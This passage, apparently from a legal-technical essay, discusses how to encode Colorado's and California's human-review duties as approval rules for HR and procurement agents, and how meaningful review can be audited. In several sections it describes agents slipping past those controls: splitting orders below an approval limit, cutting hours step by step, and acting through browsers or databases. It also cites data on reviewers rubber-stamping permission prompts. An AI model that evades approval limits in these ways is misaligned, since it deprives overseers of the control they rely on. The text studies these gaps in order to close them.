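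The second fact is still missing from the agent's tool calls because a manager reviews a score by opening a page, so the applicant system has to log page views. The log should probably include recruiters' views as well as the manager's, since the adopted wording refers to review by "the Deployer" and the October draft referred to the decision-maker. The retailer in the earlier example avoids the problem by treating everyone its agent ranked as covered, so it sends some notices about scores that nobody opened.

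According to Mondaq (2026), the October draft also considered evidence even further from the tool call, such as whether internal materials tell staff to treat the output as authoritative. A sentence in a training manual could therefore weaken the employer's case, no matter how carefully the engineers wrote the trigger.

### California's test and tools that only summarise

California's regulations cover a tool only if it is used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Colorado's definition includes outputs that "make, guide or assist" a decision, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" and asked the department to tighten it. If a hiring manager understands the score, reads the whole file and is free to disagree, the tool falls outside California's regulations, but in Colorado the manager's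 review only gives the employer evidence against the presumption.

A company that hires in both states therefore needs triggers at two points. For California, the software checks at `reject_candidate` whether a person took a real part in the decision. For Colorado, it has to start keeping records at `rank_candidates`, which may come weeks earlier. Marking `reject_candidate` as "needs a human" covers only the California requirement.

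The Colorado Department of Law confirms that the state's Act excludes tools that only "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review or administrative work. This exclusion depends on how someone uses a tool, so a list of exempt tools would not capture it. For example, Barnes & Thornburg includes outputs used to "filter, organize, or narrow information" among those that may materially influence a decision, so organizing information could be either excluded or covered. The difference is probably the basis for the order. Sorting applications by predicted fit involves a judgment about the applicants, whereas sorting them by date does not. Both could be calls to `sort_applications` that differ only in the argument.

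Whether the exclusion applies also depends on the recipient. A summary sent to a recruiter is information for human review. If it goes straight to a second agent that rejects applicants, no person reviews it, and the employer would have difficulty relying on the exclusion. The software should therefore decide for each call whether the exclusion applies, using the purpose, the arguments and the recipient. If any of these is missing, it should treat the call as covered, even though this will produce some unnecessary records and notices.

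The way a rule selects cases for human review may also affect applicants. SIFMA's *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), comments from a securities industry association, asked the department to recognise that automatically sorting out cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. Approval rules do this kind of sorting. A rule that holds every refusal for review treats all applicants alike. But if an agent predicts which applicants are risky and sends only those to a slow queue, it has classified people, and the delay may harm those in the queue whatever the reviewer decides.

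### One legal act, several tools

Once counsel decides which decisions count, the engineer has to find every call that can carry one out. The personnel agent's `terminate_employment` is the obvious one for dismissals, but a company may also be able to end someone's work by setting their status to "inactive" or giving them no more shifts.

One remedy is to label calls by their legal effect and write the rule about the label. Before it asks for a verdict, the enforcement point works out the labels from the tool and its arguments. For example, `set_status` gets the label `ends_work` if the new status is "inactive", but not if it is "full-time". In Cedar, the rule might read:

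```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  !(context has effects) ||
  context.effects.contains("ends_work")
}
unless { context has approved && context.approved };
```

The first line of the condition covers calls that nobody has labelled. Cedar would otherwise skip the prohibition for those calls. A developer who adds a new tool therefore has to get its effects labelled before the agent can use it freely.

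Labels also cause more false holds, which are holds on calls that did not need human review. The invented figures below show the trade-off for a month in which the agent's calls legally amount to 40 dismissals.

| Calls labelled `ends_work` | Calls held | Dismissals held | Dismissals missed | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `terminate_employment` only | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Also `set_status` to "inactive" | 100 | 36 | 4 | 64 |
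| Also schedules with no shifts next week | 300 | 40 | 0 | 260 |
| As above, but only if there are no shifts for four weeks and no leave on file | 124 | 39 | 1 | 85 |

Most of the false holds in the second row are for parental or sick leave, which also make an employee inactive. In the third row, the company reviews 200 more calls to find four more dismissals. The rule in the fourth row also checks stored state (what the company's systems already record about the employee), which removes 176 of the 300 holds. It misses one dismissal because the employee had a single shift left in the fourth week. The approval log doesn't contain missed dismissals, so a company would have to trace a sample of people who stopped working to fill in that column.

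### Browsers, databases and other general tools

Some tools have so many uses that their names and arguments don't reliably indicate the legal effect of a call. An agent with a browser might dismiss an employee by calling `click(412, 880)`. An agent with direct database access might do the same by changing one field in the staff table.

The simplest remedy is to replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as `update_address` and `record_training`. This produces few false holds, but developers have to build each tool, and staff have to do any task the developers did not foresee.

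If the agent must keep its database access, the company can check the result of a command before making it permanent. Most databases allow this through transactions, which group changes so that the software can keep or undo them together:

```
1  start a transaction
2  run the agent's command
3  compare each employee's status before and after
4  if an active employee is now marked as having left
   and there is no approval, undo everything and hold
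5  otherwise make the changes permanent
```

This check works however the agent words the command, but it also holds clerical corrections for approval. Suppose an import from another system wrongly marks 300 former employees as active, and the agent corrects them in one command. The check finds 300 apparent dismissals. Asking for one approval for the whole command would save time, but the reviewer could then approve a real dismissal hidden among the corrections. Asking for 300 separate approvals is safer, but the reviewer will almost certainly stop reading them.

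A company cannot start a database transaction on somebody else's website. If the site offers a login that lacks permission to dismiss anyone, the company can give the agent that login. Otherwise, it can hold every form the browser submits. If the agent updates 60 addresses a day and each takes three forms, this creates 180 false holds a day, because none of those forms dismisses anyone.

An email can itself be the legal act. Telling a contractor "we won't need you after Friday" may end the work without changing any record, so a check on stored state would miss it. The retailer prevents this by using fixed templates. A language model could instead screen free-form messages, but it would miss some dismissals and hold some harmless messages about holidays or shift changes.

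### Refusals that involve no tool call

Suppose an agent ranks 300 applicants, a manager interviews the top 15 and hires one, and the job posting closes. The 285 applicants whom the manager didn't interview didn't get the job, but the agent never made a tool call to reject them, so an approval rule had nothing to hold for approval.

The laws differ in how clearly they cover inaction. California's SB 1120 expressly forbids AI tools from delaying care on grounds of medical necessity. Colorado's Act, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, covers decisions about price, pay and other material terms if they are likely to "delay" or "effectively deny" access to things like jobs or loans. Counsel would need a further argument to apply that wording to an application nobody opened.

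An enforcement point cannot hold an omission, but it can often hold the next event that makes the omission final:

```
trigger   close_posting(job_id)
check     some application for job_id has no recorded decision
enforce   hold
```

A daily search for old undecided applications covers postings that nobody ever closes. The search should alert a named person, because in these cases the agent makes no tool call that the rule could hold.

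The false holds come from applications that need no decision, such as duplicates and withdrawals. If 1% of applications are unmarked cases like these, a posting with 300 applications has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The rule would hold nearly every large posting, even after the manager had decided every application that needed a decision. Letting the agent mark applications as withdrawn would remove most of these holds, but it would also let the agent close the posting by marking undecided applications as withdrawn. A safer design accepts a withdrawal only from the applicant's own account.

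### Harmless steps that add up

A series of small changes can have the effect of a dismissal even if every call is within the agent's limit. Suppose a scheduling agent may reduce an employee's hours by up to 15% a week without approval. If it cuts a 40-hour employee's schedule by 10% every week, the employee has about 17 hours left after eight weeks (40 × 0.9⁸). If a second agent then closes the accounts of people who work fewer than 20 hours, the employee has in effect been dismissed, though neither agent made a call that looks like a dismissal.

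A rule that covers a whole sequence of cuts compares the proposed hours with an earlier baseline, such as the employee's average over the three months before the first cut. It has to add up the changes all agents make to each employee's hours, because two agents that keep separate totals can each stay within the limit while their combined cuts exceed it.

The team also has to choose how large a reduction triggers the rule. With a limit of 50% below the baseline, the rule holds the seventh cut, when the employee is already down to 21 hours. With a limit of 30%, it holds the fourth, at 29 hours. The lower limit protects the employee earlier but holds more ordinary reductions. It might hold a warehouse's whole schedule in January, when everyone's hours are cut after the Christmas peak.

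Comparing each employee with colleagues in the same job would remove many of these seasonal holds. But it would also miss a cut that affects a whole team equally, as when an agent gradually closes a night shift. Before the engineer chooses the comparison, counsel has to decide whether such a cut counts as a series of dismissals.

Holding the seventh cut for review doesn't reverse the first six either, so if the reviewer refuses it, the employee's job is still little more than half its original size. The reviewer should receive the full sequence of cuts and have a tool to restore the employee's hours.

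### Amounts kept under a limit

Human-review laws seldom set amounts, but companies often put them in their own approval rules. Koch's procurement agent, for example, needs a person's approval for purchases above 5,000 euros. If the enforcement point holds an order for 12,000 euros, the agent may split it into three orders of 4,000 euros, simply because the smaller calls go through. The rule has to add up the orders:

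```
trigger   create_order(vendor_id, amount)
check     amount + other orders to vendor_id in the last
          30 days is more than 5,000 euros
enforce   hold
```

The total must include orders still waiting for approval. As with single-use approvals, the enforcement point has to update the total in the same step that releases an order.

Regular purchases cause most of the false holds. If a warehouse orders 1,500 euros of packaging from the same vendor every week, the fourth order takes the total to 6,000 euros. From then on the rule holds every order, though each is well under the limit and nobody has split a purchase. The purchasing department can avoid this by approving the packaging contract once, with its own cap of 7,500 euros in any 30 days.

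The agent could also split the purchase between vendors, for example by ordering four laptops from each of three shops. Totaling orders by product would catch this, but it would also combine laptops that unrelated departments bought in the same month. Totaling them by project would keep those departments' orders separate, provided the project code comes from the approved budget and not from the agent.

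## Does a recorded approval amount to the review the law requires?

A rule with the right trigger sends a case to a person and records the answer. Suppose two HR officers each approve a dismissal. One spends half an hour reading the file and agrees with the agent, and the other clicks the button without reading it. Each approval is stored as a name, a time and the word "approved". Only the first officer met Colorado's definition of meaningful human review, and the stored approvals may not show which officer that was.

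### The records Colorado proposed

The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules lists what a deployer must keep after each review:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
- the times of the review;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the affected person sent in;
- what the reviewer could find out about the tool, including its purpose, its limits, the data it takes in and the main factors behind its output;
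- the outcome, meaning whether the reviewer let the output stand, changed it or overruled it;
- a written justification.

Software can fill in most of these fields without asking the reviewer anything. The statute requires the reviewer to consider the evidence, but the draft record's entry on evidence shows only that it was available. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, which asks for records made at the time of the review that show what the reviewer considered. *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), from the securities industry group SIFMA, argues instead that a company's existing business records should satisfy the requirement.

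According to Staney, the rules Colorado adopted in November kept the review deadlines and the bar on help from AI. The National Law Review summary doesn't mention the list of records, so a company should check the published text for it before treating the six fields as law. The company has good reason to record those fields anyway, because an employer will need much of the same information to rebut the presumption of material influence.

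### Authority and independence

Software can confirm that a reviewer's account can save all three outcomes and that the reviewer was on the approved list that day. It can also test whether refusals last. If HR refuses a dismissal and the manager gets the same dismissal approved under a new case number three weeks later, with nothing new in the file, the reviewer had little real authority. A monthly query that matches refused dismissals with later departures would find such cases.

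It is harder to check whether reviewers are free from steering and retaliation, because a director's remark in the corridor leaves no record. The company can compare the pay rises of reviewers who often refuse with those of reviewers who rarely do, but the comparison won't show much with only four reviewers.

Independence is easier to check. The draft asks for a reviewer who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did, "whenever feasible". The case history and the organisation chart contain both facts:

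```
independent(reviewer, case) is true if
  the reviewer did not request, draft or make the decision, and
  nobody who made it is above the reviewer in the reporting
  line on the day of the review
```

The predicate covers the whole reporting line, because an officer has much the same reason to go along with a dismissal ordered by their manager's manager as with one ordered by their manager. In a company of eight people, everyone may report to the owner. In that case the predicate will be false for every reviewer, and somebody has to write down why an independent reviewer was not feasible.

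SIFMA objected to this criterion and wanted the test to be competence and authority, without organisational separation. Small compliance departments would find that test easier to meet. But software can look up whether a reviewer is organisationally separate, while it mostly can't determine whether a reviewer is free to overrule their own boss, because that depends on the boss.

The October draft allowed external reviewers and, as Mondaq describes it, let the deployer supervise the vendor's administration and performance. An organisation chart doesn't show the pressures on an outside firm, so the company should also check the vendor's contract. A vendor paid a fixed fee per case earns more by working faster, even if nobody asks it for a particular outcome.

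### Training

The August draft lists three subjects for training: accuracy and objectivity in decision-making, the information the tool considers, and the field in which the reviewer is judging. Software can check whether and when the reviewer completed a course. It should also check which version of the tool the course covered. If the vendor changes the ranking tool in May, a course completed in March may have covered factors the tool no longer uses.

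Under the draft, reviewers should also have more expertise when the consequences are worse. An employer can approximate this by grading its reviewers and assigning dismissal cases only to those who have experience with them. A test at the end of the course gives better evidence than an attendance list. But the reviewer in Fresno needed to suspect that a broken scanner had lowered the employee's score, and a test measures that ability only if its author thought to include a similar question.

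### Evidence and written reasons

A document system can log what the file contained when the reviewer opened it and which documents the reviewer opened. If the reviewer never opened the job application, for example, the log shows that the review was incomplete. Opening the application is only weak evidence of a review, because the reviewer may have left it on the screen without reading it.

The form can provide a stronger check by requiring the reviewer to cite a document and passage for each reason. Software can then confirm that the passage exists, but not that it supports the reason. It also can't find evidence that nobody put in the file, such as the maintenance log in the Fresno case, which the reviewer had to look for.

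The August draft requires a company to tell the affected person what type of review took place, which factors the reviewer considered and why the decision was upheld or overturned. The reasons must be specific to the evidence and not "a recitation of the ADMT's general logic". Software can roughly check this by comparing the reviewer's text with the agent's draft reasons and with the same reviewer's last hundred cases. If 90 of those cases contain the same paragraph, an auditor should read them. A reviewer can have an honest reason to repeat a paragraph, such as 90 applicants lacking the same licence, and can also evade the comparison by having a chatbot rephrase it.

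### The bar on automated help

Such a chatbot would also break the bar on help from AI. The August draft makes this bar harder to write as a rule, because if the tool seems to have malfunctioned, the draft accepts a review in which the company corrects the tool and runs the decision again. The tool then produces a new output during a review it may not assist. A workable reading is that the reviewer diagnoses the fault alone, the corrected tool makes a new recommendation outside the review, and the reviewer judges the result. A rule that blocks every AI call about the application would prevent the second run, so the workflow needs a step in which the reviewer allows the second run.

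Minor software features raise the same problem. A case system that sorts documents by "relevance" may use a language model to do it, and sorting by date avoids any question of whether a model helped with the review. A company might also want a model to judge whether the reviewer's written reasons address the evidence. If the model does this in an audit after the case has closed, it has not helped with the review. If it sends weak reasons back to the reviewer for improvement, the company will find it harder to claim that the model played no part.

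### Not defaulting to the output

Agreement with the tool does not show that the reviewer defaulted to it. Crenshaw argued against the October presumption that a trained reviewer can reach the same answer independently. The record of one case rarely shows which happened. Employers do not yet know what evidence will be enough to establish an independent human decision, though Barnes & Thornburg expect enforcement to clarify this gradually.

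Crenshaw also summarised the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That leaves out the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. Software is worst at checking those two duties, so a company that adopted the Chamber's version could easily automate its compliance.

California's test has a similar gap. The reviewer must "review and analyze" the output, as Zweifel-Keegan puts it, but a log doesn't show whether the reviewer analyzed it, just as it doesn't show whether they exercised independent judgment.

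### How reviewers behave

Research on human oversight gives little reason to assume that a reviewer who can refuse will do so when it matters. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions these policies give them. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. The survey covers public bodies, but the evidence about human judgment it relies on is not specific to them.

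A hiring experiment comes closer to the retailer's case. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants were free to disagree, but they favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. The hires were hypothetical, and a manager who has to work with the new employee might be more careful.

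Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with classifications that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. All the radiologists had the training and authority to judge the images, and had the images in front of them. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

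Repeated requests seem to make reviewers less careful. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were harmful.

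Anthropic also reports a controlled experiment that a research vendor ran with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Reviewers of dismissals may well do better than 13.6%, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in a poor result, since it was about to replace the requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline over a session is harder to discount, because the stakes were low from the start.

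According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests already off. Programmers are free to do this with their own projects, but when the law requires human review, the reviewer's screen should not offer either option.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan is one substantial document that guides all the later work, whereas a permission request is one of dozens. Users probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste and not because they found a mistake, but the figure still suggests that people engage more with a whole proposal than with a stream of small ones. An HR officer is likely to give more thought to a complete dismissal file than to separate requests to stop the pay, cancel the pass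 and send the letter.

### The Cigna case

The best-known example of fast approval under a duty of review comes from health insurance. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims for treatments that did not match an accepted diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment.

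Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled only on whether the complaint was adequate, not on whether Cigna had broken the law.

Each denial had a licensed doctor's signature, so a rule that checked only for a qualified approver would have released all of them. The practice shows up in the timing. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, enough to keep about 70 doctors busy full-time for the whole two months.

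### How many reviewers it takes

A company can do this calculation before it switches on an approval rule. If a reviewer has six hours a day for cases, or 360 minutes, then

```
reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ 360
```

| Cases per day | 5 minutes each | 20 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 13.9 | 55.6 | 166.7 |

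Using the formula in reverse, to work out how much time reviewers have for each case, is often more revealing. An employer with two reviewers and 200 cases a day has 3.6 minutes for each case. If counsel thinks a fair reading of the file takes 20 minutes, the process will fail the legal test on most days, however good the reviewers are. The employer then has to hire more reviewers, hold fewer calls for review or let fewer decisions depend on the agent.

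Holding calls that don't need review adds to reviewers' workload. In the earlier example of dismissals made through several tools, the broadest rule held 300 calls a month and a narrower one held 124. At half an hour per call, reviewing them takes 150 hours and 62 hours respectively. One reviewer has about 132 hours in a month of 22 working days, enough to handle the narrower rule. The broadest rule needs a second reviewer and catches one more dismissal.

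Reviews on request are harder to plan because the company does not control how many people will ask. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 Colorado applicants a month and 2% of them ask for a review that takes 45 minutes. One reviewer can finish 176 of the 200 requests, so the backlog grows by 24 a month. The employer will meet the 45-day deadline at first, but after eleven months 264 cases are waiting, which is six weeks' work, and every new request will miss the deadline. If 10% of applicants ask, the employer needs nearly six reviewers from the start.

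*Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, argued for narrow implementing rules, warning that attaching notices and review rights to routine matters would spread staff thin and leave less time for people with serious losses. It gave no figures, and according to Mondaq, the Act already excluded routine operational decisions. The concern is sound where a company creates the extra work itself by holding every decision for review to be safe. Reviewing dismissals before written warnings reduces the harm, and sorting by type of decision requires no prediction about the employee.

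### Minimum times and override rates

Software can't observe a judgment, so companies measure things that tend to accompany one. A minimum viewing time is the easiest to add. A rule that rejects any approval within two minutes would have stopped batches like Cigna's, but it would not stop a reviewer who opens ten files in separate tabs and waits. Elapsed time can also overstate how long a review took. In the Fresno record, the reviewer opened the case at 13:02 and submitted the report at 10:47 the next day, but spent most of those 21 hours and 45 minutes on other things. Measuring scrolling and typing would be more accurate, but it would require closer surveillance of the reviewers, and people soon learn to scroll without reading.

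Timestamps are more useful in bulk, because together they can reveal problems that no single record would. If one reviewer's cases add up to 14 hours of reading in an eight-hour day, the times are wrong or the cases overlap.

Under the August draft, a full reversal of the decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". Reversals do show that somebody is able to refuse, but a reviewer can also reverse a decision carelessly. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 dismissals, 50 of which are wrong, and two reviewers each refuse 50, an override rate of 5%. The careful reviewer refuses exactly the 50 wrong ones, while the other refuses 50 at random and on average catches only two or three of the wrong ones.

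The overturn rate becomes a worse measure of review when managers set a target for it. If they expect reviewers to overturn 5% of cases, a busy reviewer will overturn the ones that nobody will argue about, such as minor warnings. A low rate can also occur when reviewers do their job properly. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum. That review counts as meaningful even though the refusal stands.

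An override rate is most useful for helping an auditor decide whose files to check. If three reviewers refuse between 4% and 7% of similar cases and a fourth refuses none in six months, the auditor should read a sample of the fourth reviewer's files.

### Planted errors

A company can measure a reviewer's attention directly by planting a case with a known mistake, such as a dismissal for absence on days when the employee was on approved leave, and recording whether the reviewer catches it. Approving the planted case must have no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, so the enforcement point has to recognise the case and stop the call whatever the reviewer decides.

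A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to identify someone who approves everything, but too few to rank two conscientious officers.

Reviewers can pass the test by recognising the planted errors. If the fictional employees have no payroll history, reviewers will tell each other to check only that. The test also covers only the mistakes its author invented. An officer who always compares absence dates with the leave calendar may never question a productivity score. Planting several kinds of error, copied from real cases that went wrong, reduces both problems.

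### Judging before seeing the output

A company can also ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the tool's, and log both that answer and their final one. If a reviewer switches to the tool's answer in nearly every disagreement, the log is fairly good evidence that they are defaulting to the tool.

The method may improve the judgment as well as record it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI suggestion, including one that asks for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations of the AI's answer did. But participants liked them least, so an employer can expect complaints from its reviewers and some pressure to remove the extra step.

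Under an approval rule, asking a reviewer to approve a dismissal also reveals that the agent proposed it. To hide this, the software has to give the reviewer a file without the proposal and ask what action, if any, the facts support. Some files should concern employees whom the agent did not propose to dismiss, which adds to reviewers' workload. Reviewers can also cheat by entering "no action" every time and giving their real answer after they see the agent's proposal, but their initial answers will then look implausibly uniform.

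None of this shows what a reviewer would have decided if the output had been the opposite. A company can estimate that for reviewers as a group. It removes the outcomes from 200 closed cases and gives each file to two reviewers, assigning them at random so that one gets a copy recommending dismissal and the other gets a copy recommending that the employee be kept. If reviewers dismiss in 70% of the files that recommend dismissal and 40% of the files that recommend keeping the employee, the recommendation changed the result in at least 30 of every 100 cases.

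The exercise takes 400 reviews, or 200 hours at half an hour each, and reviewers who know it is an exercise may be unusually careful. Even so, it tests for defaulting, in Colorado's sense of the word, more directly than a log of live cases can. An employer that found a gap of 30 points would know, well before a regulator asked, that its stored approvals are poor evidence of independent review.

### Whether imperfect review is still worth having

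Defenders of human review can accept these findings and still want a person involved, because even weak reviewers correct some mistakes. If the agent proposes 50 wrongful dismissals and reviewers catch 13.6% of them, the rate for Anthropic's testers, about seven people keep their jobs. The record also identifies someone who can be asked for reasons, which makes it harder for the employer to blame the software. A legal incentive to review may also improve review over time. Crenshaw complained that the October presumption would remove that incentive by giving employers too little credit for review.

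The argument is stronger for reviews on request, where the reviewer receives a single contested case with a specific objection rather than one in a long series of routine approvals. In an example from the August draft, a landlord's tool counts rental violations against a tenant, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The tool never had that information, and the tenant supplies it with the request, so even a reviewer who trusts the tool has something new to act on. Contestability makes it the purpose of the right to bring a material objection before someone who can change the outcome. The experiments on deference tested people who had only the file and the recommendation, so their results apply less to such cases.

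Adding a human reviewer to a good automatic check may catch few extra errors, at least among those visible in the text. When Anthropic compared its testers with its classifier on the same 1,053 commands, the classifier missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. The law can still require a human reviewer, because a classifier's approval does not meet a duty to have a human decide.

Green's second objection is harder to answer because it concerns how having reviewers changes what a company does. Suppose a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would be acceptable without a reviewer. With reviewers who catch 13.6% of the errors, a company might feel able to use a cheaper tool. If that tool is wrong in more than about 5.8% of cases, more people suffer a wrongful decision than with the first tool and no reviewers (0.058 × 0.864 ≈ 0.05), even though each of those decisions has a signed approval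 on file.

Green therefore proposes that public agencies justify using a tool and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it. An employer can gather similar evidence before the agent goes live by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch. It can then decide whether the tool is acceptable at the error rate that remains after review.

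## What happens to exceptions, open standards and deadlines?

Even a careful reviewer helps only the people whose cases the duty covers, and only if the review comes in time. Laws often define coverage and timing in wording that software handles badly, such as an "unless" clause, the phrase "commercially reasonable" or a limit of 45 days. Logicians and legal philosophers studied these problems long before companies wrote rules for agents, and their results help explain how a rule that looks faithful to the law can go wrong.

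### Exceptions and the meaning of "not"

Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned a large part of a British statute into rules that a computer could run, in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They used Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "conclusion if conditions". Two of the rules, much simplified, are:

```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk_since_1983(X), parent(Y, X),
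              citizen_or_settled(Y).
citizen(X) :- newborn_found_abandoned_in_uk(X),
              not contrary_shown(X).
```

The upper rule covers a child born in the United Kingdom to a parent who is a citizen or settled there. The lower one covers an abandoned newborn, whom the Act presumes to meet those conditions "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats `not contrary_shown(X)` as true if it tries to prove the contrary and fails, which programmers call negation as failure. If the parents come forward a year later and neither was a citizen or settled, someone adds that fact, and the program no longer concludes that the child is a citizen. This differs from ordinary logic, in which adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

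Negation as failure suits the abandoned child because the Act makes the answer depend on what someone has shown. Other exceptions leave open whether it does. Zweifel-Keegan describes one such exception to California's duty to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. It covers tools that a business uses solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, provided the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. If an engineer writes the discrimination condition as `not shown_to_discriminate(tool)`, an employer that has never tested its tool gets the exception. If the engineer writes `shown_not_to_discriminate(tool)`, only an employer with test results gets it. The two versions allocate the burden of proof differently, though both look like fair renderings of the sentence, so counsel should choose between them.

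Sometimes the law makes it. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft covers disputes about personal data that the company got from someone other than the person concerned. If the company has no documents to support the data, the person's assertion is enough to establish that they are wrong:

```
inaccurate(D) :- disputed(D), not supplied_by_person(D),
                 not documented(D).
```

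The rule counts a missing document against the company, as intended in the draft. It also counts against the company if nobody recorded where the data came from, a case the draft does not address.

### Ranking a rule above its exception

Programmers can write each exception into the general rule, but then they must edit a working rule for every new exception. Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, keeps exceptions as separate rules and ranks the rules. A defeasible rule (written ⇒) gives its conclusion unless a conflicting rule defeats it.

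Article 22 of the GDPR has several layers of this kind. Its ban on solely automated decisions has an exception for contracts, which has its own exception for special category data such as health data, which in turn gives way to explicit consent. (The article has other exceptions, omitted here.)

```
r1  software alone decides, with significant effects  ⇒ forbidden
r2  the decision is necessary for a contract          ⇒ permitted
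r3  it uses special category data                     ⇒ forbidden
r4  as r2, and the person explicitly consented to the
    use of those data, with suitable safeguards       ⇒ permitted

r2 > r1,   r3 > r2,   r4 > r3
```

The sign > means "outranks". The logic concludes "permitted" only if at least one applicable rule supports that result and every applicable rule against it is outranked by an applicable rule in favour. Suppose a lender's agent decides on loans and counsel accepts that automation is necessary for the contract. Then r2 defeats r1 and the agent may decide alone. If the agent uses a diagnosis in the file, r3 defeats r2 and the agent must not decide alone. With explicit consent, r4 applies and the agent may again decide alone.

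If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, the logic yields neither conclusion. The enforcement point should then refer the decision to a person, because failing to derive a prohibition doesn't mean the action is permitted.

Lawyers have maxims for ranking rules: a specific law prevails over a general one, a later law over an earlier one, and a higher authority over a lower one. These maxims can conflict, for example when an older specific law meets a newer general one, so counsel has to state the ranking for each pair of rules.

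Because any prohibition in Cedar beats every permission, a separate `permit` rule for contracts would have no effect against r1. The author has to put all the layers into the prohibition's exception:

```
unless {
  context.contract_necessary &&
  (!context.special_data || context.explicit_consent)
}
```

This expression gives the same verdicts as the four ranked rules if all three facts are present and `explicit_consent` includes the safeguards. But it is harder for a lawyer to check against the article, and adding another exception will mean editing it.

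### Open texture

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a core of clear cases and a margin of uncertain ones. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people can reasonably disagree about a toy car or roller skates. Hart called this feature "open texture", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. He thought better drafting could not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

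Lawmakers also leave some matters open on purpose by using standards such as "reasonable" or "fair". The nationality program does not define such standards. For example, the Act requires "good character" for naturalisation, and the program leaves that judgment to its user.

Colorado's right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors for deciding how far that goes:

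- the type of review required;
- the size of the harm;
- whether the harm can be reversed;
- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence;
- the company's size and capacity;
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* said this list of factors was meant to provide clarity. The list does clarify what a company must consider, but the draft required companies to weigh the factors together, with no single factor being decisive. It also put the burden on the company to show, with specific evidence, that a review is not commercially reasonable.

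The draft presumed that review is reasonable for "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". A company could rebut the presumption by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) objected that "basic human need" had no definition and asked that the term never cover lending. The October draft kept the presumption and, as Mondaq reports, named food, shelter and required medical care as examples. The National Law Review's summary of the adopted rules confirms the burden of proof and several of the factors but does not mention the presumption, so a team should check the published text for it before encoding it as law.

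### A threshold, a score or a person

Suppose a small property manager in Colorado uses a tool to set deposits and decide which leases to renew, and has to encode the phrase "commercially reasonable".

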